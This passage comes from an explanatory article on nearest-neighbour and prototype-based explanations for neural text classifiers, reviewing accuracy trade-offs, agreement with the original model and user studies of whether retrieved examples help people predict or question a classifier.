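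The voting classifier may be less sensitive to the word, or its score may be too coarse to show the effect. If all 375 neighbours have the same label before and after the word is removed, the word scores zero however far the vector moved. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their method may give no word much importance when a review expresses its opinion in several ways.

Conformity did well at picking out known spurious cues in natural language inference. For example, the word "cat" is more common in contradictions in SNLI. Its average importance rank in those examples was 1.42 with conformity and 3.62 with confidence, where rank 1 is the most important word. However, Wallace and colleagues report that the training examples retrieved for SST and SNLI were not interpretable to people, unlike the images in the original work.

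### Fewer voters

A list of 375 votes is too long to read. Su and colleagues instead take one vector per text from the penultimate layer and let the five nearest training texts vote on the label. They call this a wrapper box and tested it with three fine-tuned language models on two datasets, neither about sentiment. From ToxiGen, they used 9,900 statements that GPT-3 had generated and people had rated for toxicity. The other dataset, e-SNLI, adds written explanations to SNLI's roughly 570,000 sentence pairs.

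| Model | ToxiGen: network / vote | e-SNLI: network / vote |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85% / 81.59% | 90.28% / 90.39% |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77% / 83.73% | 91.75% / 90.98% |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38% / 81.38% | 90.85% / 90.23% |

None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant, although DeBERTa's loss on e-SNLI came close.

Su and colleagues also tried replacing the training texts with two or three cluster centres and giving each new text the label of the nearest centre. Accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, presumably because training had already grouped texts with the same label together. One ToxiGen cluster contained 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, so a complete explanation of a prediction from that cluster would have to list all 5,180.

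This illustrates a trade-off they describe between accuracy, completeness and brevity. Showing every text that contributed to a decision explains it completely, but the list may be too long to read. Showing only a few is easier to read but leaves out part of the reason. Letting fewer texts vote makes the explanation both short and complete, but may reduce accuracy. With five voting texts, the loss in accuracy seems small, so there is little reason not to show all five.

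Showing only the nearest text can be misleading. In one ToxiGen example, the neighbours' vote labelled a harmful statement "benign", although the closest training text was labelled "harmful". Su and colleagues suggest that when a shortened list would contradict the prediction, it may be more intuitive to show neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. That would be a bad idea in debugging, because the neighbours that disagree with the prediction are among the most useful on the list.

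The neighbours explain only the wrapper box, not the neural network, and the two classifiers sometimes use different vectors. The wrapper box averages the vectors of all the tokens, whereas the standard classifiers built on BART and DeBERTa pass a single token's vector to the final step.

### How many texts a vote depends on

Removing a text from a vote requires no retraining. The next nearest text takes its place, and the developer recounts the votes. In the first film-site example, all five neighbours have the label "negative". Correcting the mislabelled fifth review would change the vote from 5–0 to 4–1, so the result would still be "negative".

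Su and colleagues measured how many texts they had to remove to change a predicted label. They removed the nearest text with that label, counted the votes of the five nearest remaining texts, and repeated this until the majority changed. With two labels, the number of removals is two less than the number of texts with the predicted label that are closer than the third text with the other label. The median was 211 texts on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI, which has three labels. So for at least half of the ToxiGen statements, removing all five texts that decided the label would not change it.

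The procedure took less than a second per text. It succeeded every time, as it must, because removing enough examples with the majority label eventually changes the majority. Yang and colleagues ran an influence-based search on a logistic regression and found sets of training examples whose removal flipped the prediction for only about 27% of ToxiGen statements.

These results concern only the vote. The encoder had also learned from the removed texts, and Su and colleagues note that they didn't retrain it. In a vote, removing more of the nearest neighbours that support a label can never strengthen that label. But when Yadav and Chaudhuri removed neighbours and retrained the whole image network, removing more neighbours didn't steadily change more labels. Removing images chosen by influence functions had a similar effect, although they looked for those images in a sample of only 1,000.

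### What the vote leaves unexplained

The developer can now see exactly how the neighbours produced the label, but not why the encoder made them neighbours. All ten neighbours of the Marrick review have the label "negative", so the vote is 10–0. The list was the same in case A, where the negation caused the original classifier's error, and in case B, where the director's name did. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the vote and still has to edit the text.

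Voting can also introduce a fault that the original classifier didn't have. Differences at right angles to *w* don't affect the linear step, but differences in any direction can affect the vote. In case A, Marrick's name largely determined the neighbours but hardly affected the original label. When the neighbours vote, her name can affect the label too. Of the 500 training reviews that name her, 375 are negative. If a review's five neighbours were a random draw from those 500, the vote would be negative about 90% of the time, whatever the reviewer thought of the film.

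The choice of layer also matters. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, let the neighbours in a single layer vote, each with a weight of 1/*k*. They tested this method, EBE-DNN, on three image datasets with ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, votes in layers 16 and 19 were about as accurate as the network itself, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the choice of layer.

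The neighbours varied between layers too. For one picture of a car, the early layers mostly retrieved images with similar colours, and the middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets and headlights. Some neighbours from the deepest layers had little in common with the picture except that they were vehicles with wheels. Votes in different layers can therefore be about equally accurate while relying on different training images. Each layer's neighbours fully explain that layer's vote, but accuracy alone is no reason to prefer one set as an explanation of the original network.

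Dong and colleagues also take the features shared by a cat picture's neighbours, such as triangular ears and white fur around the mouth, as signs of what the network relies on. They didn't edit the picture to check, so this is a guess, like "the classifier dislikes Marrick".

In some systems, most of the classification happens before the vote. Su and colleagues tried wrapper boxes on large language models without fine-tuning and found that voting directly on their vectors could be much less accurate. They therefore trained a logistic regression on the vectors and used its output as the input to the vote. With two labels, that output is effectively one number per text. The five training texts with the most similar scores then vote, and they need not share a subject, a phrase or a tone with the new text. On ToxiGen, this method reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for a prompted Llama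 2 model, but the comparison is uneven because the prompted model had no labelled examples. The logistic regression alone might well have been as accurate as the vote.

### Retrieval in interpretable language models

A model can be built for interpretability and still retrieve training texts that play no part in its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, a text generator called Steerling-8B. It calculates its token scores partly from a set of named concepts, but the system retrieves training texts in a separate step, after Steerling has generated a passage. The system averages the passage's internal vectors and uses a small trained network to convert the average into the vector space of another model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. It then searches about 11 billion stored pieces of text for the closest matches.

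Madsen and colleagues call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They report that when they searched for stored pieces using the pieces' own vectors, the top ten results included the right one 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed index works, but not that the retrieved texts affected the output. For the developer, these neighbours are similar to those from a separate encoder.

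Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, come closer to a vote. Their text generator, PRISM, has a bank of learned vectors called prototypes. For each token it generates, it selects the few prototypes most similar to its final internal vector *z* and splits the token scores into separate contributions:

scores = *Wr* + Σ *a_i* *Wp_i*

Here *p_i* is a prototype, *a_i* is its cosine similarity to *z*, *W* is the matrix that turns a vector into token scores, and *r* is the part of *z* that the weighted prototypes don't account for. On average, models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters stayed within 2.5 percentage points of comparable standard models or did better.

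However, *r* is defined as whatever is left over, so this equation would hold for any set of prototypes. It explains a prediction only to the extent that *r* contributes little, which is why PRISM's training penalises a large *r*. The prototypes are cluster centres rather than training texts. To connect one to actual texts, Ley and colleagues look for training passages close to it, which is another neighbour search.

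### Measuring disagreement with the original classifier

A developer who keeps the original classifier and uses the vote only to explain it should at least report how often the two give different labels. The two can have similar accuracy and still disagree often. In the SST experiment, the LSTM was wrong on 13.3% of sentences and the vote on 13.4%. They could have disagreed on as few as 0.1% of the sentences, or on as many as 26.7% if they were never wrong on the same sentence.

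The ToxiGen results show that the difference can matter. The precision and recall that Su and colleagues report for DeBERTa imply that the network labelled 298 of the 940 test statements toxic and the vote labelled 257. The two therefore disagreed on at least 41 statements, or 4.4%, although their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The vote raised fewer false alarms but caught 68% of the toxic statements, compared with the network's 74%.

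Yadav and Chaudhuri measured how often the label of the single nearest neighbour matched the network's prediction, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the last layer, the two matched for 99.8% of MNIST digits and 88.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, they matched for only 32.8%. These rates include correct predictions, but a developer who is debugging mostly cares about the errors.

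The two classifiers probably disagree more often on errors. Schmaltz (2021), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, trained a vote to reproduce the decisions of a BERT-based model one word at a time. For each word, the method finds the eight words in the stored texts with the closest vectors, and then takes the sign of

β + Σ *w_k* (tanh(*s_k*) + γ *Y_k*)

where *s_k* is the original model's score for neighbour *k*, and *Y_k* is +1 or −1 depending on the label of the text it came from. The weights *w_k* are larger for closer neighbours and add up to 1. Training sets only β, γ and how quickly the weights fall with distance. The neighbours thus contribute both their labels and the original model's opinion of them, which should make agreement easier to achieve.

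In a test on finding grammatical errors, the vote agreed with the original model on 94% to 97% of words. This is less impressive than it sounds, since most words contain no error. The two disagreed more often where either was wrong, and Schmaltz proposes withholding a prediction when they disagree. The vote could also be updated in some ways without retraining. Adding 50,000 correct news sentences to the stored texts raised its score on a mixture of learners' English and news from 26 to 40 out of 100.

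Schmaltz applied the idea to sentiment with a model trained on about 3,400 IMDB reviews. The original model supplied the label, and the system accepted it only if enough of the review's words had close neighbours and a clear vote.

| Test texts | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on accepted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDB reviews | 92.8% | 96.2% | 78 of 488 |
| Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 88.7% | 98.1% | 52 of 488 |
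| Tweets | 77.8% | 81.4% | 576 of 4,750 |

The gain on the original reviews is about three fewer errors than expected among 78, so it may be due to chance. The gain on the edited reviews is more convincing, with one error instead of the expected six or so. In every case, the system rejected more than 80% of the texts.

For the film site, the developer could run both classifiers on 1,000 labelled reviews held back from training and report the results as in this invented table:

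| Original classifier | Reviews | Vote gives the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 920 | 12 (1.3%) |
| Wrong | 80 | 28 (35%) |
| All | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |

The classifier and the neighbour vote disagree on only 4% of reviews overall, but on more than a third of the classifier's errors. With only two labels, the vote must be right in those 28 cases. The encoder placed each of these reviews mostly among texts with the correct label and the linear step still got it wrong, so that step is the first place to look. In the other 52 cases both are wrong, and the cause is more likely to be in the encoder or the training labels, though the matching labels don't prove that the two methods reached them for the same reason.

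In this comparison, each neighbour should vote with its stored label. If it votes with the original classifier's prediction instead, as in the method of Wallace and colleagues, some agreement with the classifier is automatic. The first misjudged review lies 4.6 from the decision boundary, so every penultimate-layer neighbour within 4.6 of the review would vote "negative".

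## Testing whether neighbours help people understand the model

Even when neighbours decide the label, seeing them may not help a person predict what the classifier will do next. A team can test whether people understand the film site's classifier by counting how often they correctly predict its label for a new or edited review, find a fault that a colleague planted in its training data, and reject its wrong predictions. Trust and satisfaction need separate measures, because people may like an explanation without learning anything from it. In a study of medical advice, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) measured how often people correctly predicted a system's advice and how well they thought they understood it. To measure persuasion, they also counted how often people followed the advice, whether or not it was right.

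### Predicting a film-review classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tests of how well people predict a model's output. In forward simulation, people study explained examples, then predict the model's output for new texts. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the text.

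The tests were designed to prevent people from succeeding without understanding the model. Many explanations reveal the predicted label, so people predicted outputs only for texts whose explanations they hadn't seen. The model was right on only half of the texts, so guessing the correct label didn't help. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits left the prediction unchanged.

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about film-review sentences and about census records, from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. One of the five explanation methods used a prototype model, which gives label *c* the score

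max over *p* in *P_c* of e^(−‖*g*(*x*) − *p*‖²)

where *g*(*x*) is the text's embedding and *P_c* is a set of learned vectors for that label, 40 of them in the film-review task. The closest prototype therefore decides the label. This model was 80.6% accurate on the reviews, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary network. The students saw the closest prototype as a sentence, along with the label's score and up to six important words.

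The table shows the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The Anchor method lists words that almost guarantee the label, and the boundary method shows a series of edits that flips it.

| Explanation | Film reviews, both tests | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
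| Boundary | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 18 points. This is encouraging, but the figure combines results for film reviews and census records. Hase and Bansal found two significant effects in 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The students also made predictions for the same edits twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Accuracy rose with all five methods, by six points on average, so part of the gain may come from seeing the edits a second time.

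The words marked as important may also have helped more than the similar sentence did. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and kept that label when an edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" along with some other words. The prototype method showed a sentence that called another film not great but acceptable, and marked "but" and "funny" as important. With this explanation or LIME's, five of six answers were right, up from three of six. In another case, the method marked no words, and Hase and Bansal couldn't tell why the prototype was similar. For that sentence, only 7 of 13 answers were right across all methods, and no method improved on the first round.

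The forward test may have understated how much the examples help, because students had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained texts, and some found this difficult. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes might help only when people see them beside the text in question. A developer reading a neighbour list does see them this way, so the counterfactual result is more relevant. But unlike the prototypes in this study, the film site's neighbours don't decide its classifier's labels.

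Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking colleagues whether they find the neighbours helpful therefore can't replace testing whether the neighbours improve their predictions.

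Some recent studies apply similar tests to other kinds of explanation for text models. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants used concept-based explanations to predict a classifier's output for beer reviews and news articles, and rated the explanations separately. The classifiers were right about 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so careful readers could predict most outputs correctly by judging the texts themselves, without learning anything about the classifiers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) test explanations that language models give of their own answers.

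The first of these used language models as well as people to make the predictions. Language models are cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanations. This seems especially likely with sentiment, because a language model can judge a review without help. A team that wants a quick pilot can test for this by giving the simulator random reviews in place of the neighbours. If it predicts just as well, it isn't using anything specific to the neighbours.

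### Similar reviews as help with a decision

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, which measures success at the task rather than understanding of the model. A word-counting classifier was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 online workers, who each judged 20 reviews. In the example condition, workers also saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data.

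People with no help were right 51.1% of the time, and seeing only the similar reviews did not significantly improve their accuracy. Seeing the classifier's label raised accuracy to 61.9%, and seeing the label with the similar reviews raised it to 69.7%. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 72.5%, when people saw the label with important words highlighted.

The similar reviews may have helped only by persuading people to follow the classifier more often. Someone who follows it in a fraction *t* of cases, without regard to whether it is right, has an accuracy of

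0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*)

Following the classifier 66% of the time gives an accuracy of about 61.9%, and following it 77% of the time gives about 69.7%. The whole gain could therefore occur even if nobody got better at spotting the classifier's mistakes. Lai and Tan report that people shown highlighted words followed the classifier 78.7% of the time, for which the formula gives 71.2%, close to the actual 72.5%. Highlighting random words also made people follow the classifier more often than showing the label alone did. The study did not include a matching condition with random reviews, which would have shown whether similarity mattered.

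Persuasive explanations help when the classifier is much better than the person, but a developer examining errors needs explanations that encourage doubt. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, separated helpful from harmful persuasion by recording people's decisions before and after they saw an AI system's advice. Among 274 participants, no style of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone. Styles that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

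### Poor results for similar cases

Several studies of decisions based on recorded facts rather than text also count against explaining by similar cases. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations of invented decisions about matters such as loans and car insurance. In one, the similar-case explanation told a driver that a similar customer had later had an accident. Among 325 people who each saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference to how just they found the decisions. Another 65 people compared four styles for the same decision and rated similar cases as less fair and less appropriate than an explanation of what would have changed the outcome.

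In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a real model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The researchers conclude that people generally saw explanations by similar cases as less fair, but the evidence is weak. The differences from two other styles of explanation had *p*-values of 0.06 and 0.08, and appeared only after the analysis adjusted for people's existing views.

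A low fairness rating can also mean that an explanation worked. Some of the predictions were unfair in that changing only the defendant's race would have reversed them. People rated these predictions lower, and the difference was larger when they saw similar cases than when they saw a list of the model's feature weights (*p* = 0.07). This is closer to testing whether people can find a fault than whether they are satisfied. One participant sensibly doubted a prediction because only a little over half of 22 identical defendants had reoffended.

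The insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues measured understanding more directly. People saw 18 situations with advice to take a higher or lower dose than usual, then predicted the advice for 30 new ones. Some were given a rule as the explanation, such as a temperature threshold, and others were given examples of past situations. Rules slightly improved understanding, but both rules and examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions. Dodge quotes these results in his argument against similar cases, and the advantage of rules fits his point that such cases leave out the decision boundary. But the researchers had written the explanations for a fictitious system, so the study didn't test retrieved neighbours.

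Su, Li and Lease, who proposed wrapper boxes, reply that the systems people rated poorly did not offer faithful explanations. This is a fair objection to applying the ratings to every system that shows similar cases. In the reoffending study, for instance, the model was a logistic regression that didn't use the cases shown. The prototype result also gives the reply some support, because the displayed example did decide the label there. But faithful explanations may not prevent overreliance, because a reader can't tell from five reviews whether they decided the label. A direct test would show two groups the same lists, ask one group to predict the output of a classifier that uses the lists and the other to predict the output of a classifier that doesn't, and compare their accuracy.

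There was little user testing to draw on before these studies. In their survey, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five adequate user tests. Their search returned 1,102 results, but they read only 90 papers in full, and 34 of those described the kind of system they were looking for. They mention one favourable result, from a 2003 user test by an Irish group, which found that retrieved cases had some explanatory value.

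Results from image classification are more positive. *Probable-Class Nearest-Neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people judged bird and dog photographs more accurately when they saw neighbours from several probable classes than when they saw examples from the top class alone. The equivalent for a two-label sentiment classifier would be to show the nearest reviews with each label. Casolin and colleagues cite another image study, by Humer and colleagues, in which examples helped people identify wrong advice, and a bird study by Morrison and colleagues in which examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive.

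These results may not carry over to text. People can compare photographs at a glance, but they have to read each similar review and work out what it shares with the original. Lai and Tan's participants took 14.4 minutes on average when they saw similar reviews but no predicted label, longer than in any other condition.

### A study for one sentiment classifier

A team can test its own neighbour lists with about 24 people who will use them or have similar experience. The study compares three conditions: no list, the five nearest training reviews, and five random training reviews. The random reviews should have the same mix of stored labels as the neighbours and be similar in length. Both lists leave out similarity scores because they would reveal which list is random. Each person works under all three conditions but sees each review only once.

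| Task | What people see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | A review, its correct label, the classifier's label, any list, and an edited version | Predict the classifier's label for the edited version |
| Find a planted fault | A misclassified review and any list | Choose the cause of the error from four possibilities |
| Reject wrong predictions | An ambiguous extract, then the classifier's label and any list | Label the extract before and after seeing the classifier's label |

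For the prediction task, someone outside the study writes natural edits to held-back reviews, and the team selects 48 of these edits. The classifier should be correct on half of the original reviews and half of the edited versions, and half of the edits should change the classifier's label. Otherwise, people could do well by judging the sentiment themselves or by always predicting no change. No participant sees the edited version's neighbours, because their labels would give away the answer.

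Each person makes predictions for 16 edits in each condition, which gives 384 answers per condition. If about 65% of them are right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions extends about seven percentage points either way. It will be somewhat wider in practice because answers from the same person or about the same edit are related. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and test items. With an interval this wide, the study can detect an improvement of about ten points but will often miss a three-point improvement.

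Suppose people are right 55% of the time without a list, 63% with random reviews that have the same labels as the neighbours, and 64% with the neighbours. Nearly all of the benefit then comes from seeing reviews with those labels, and similarity adds little. Comparing the neighbours only with no list would have made them look useful.

To plant faults, the team inserts six invented names into the training data and trains a copy of the classifier on it. Three names appear only in negative reviews, and the other three appear equally in positive and negative ones. For each name, the team then picks a misclassified positive review containing it and edits the review to find the cause of the error. It should keep only cases where a one-sided name caused the error or an evenly distributed name did not. The neighbours may contain the name in both kinds of case, so the task also shows how often people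 blame a harmless name. With six cases per person, the task can detect only large differences.

The rejection task needs extracts that people find hard, because most people can label a full film review correctly without help. The reviewer's star rating can serve as the correct answer, and the classifier should be wrong on half of the extracts. The team then calculates how often people who started with the right label kept it when the classifier was wrong, and how often people who started with the wrong label changed it when the classifier was right. A list of neighbours that merely persuades people to agree with the classifier will raise the second rate and lower the first.

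The team asks about trust and satisfaction last and reports those answers separately. If neighbours raise the ratings but don't help people do any of the tasks better than random reviews do, the team has no reason to show them as explanations. If neighbours also make people accept more wrong predictions, the team should remove them from any screen where people decide whether to accept the classifier's label.
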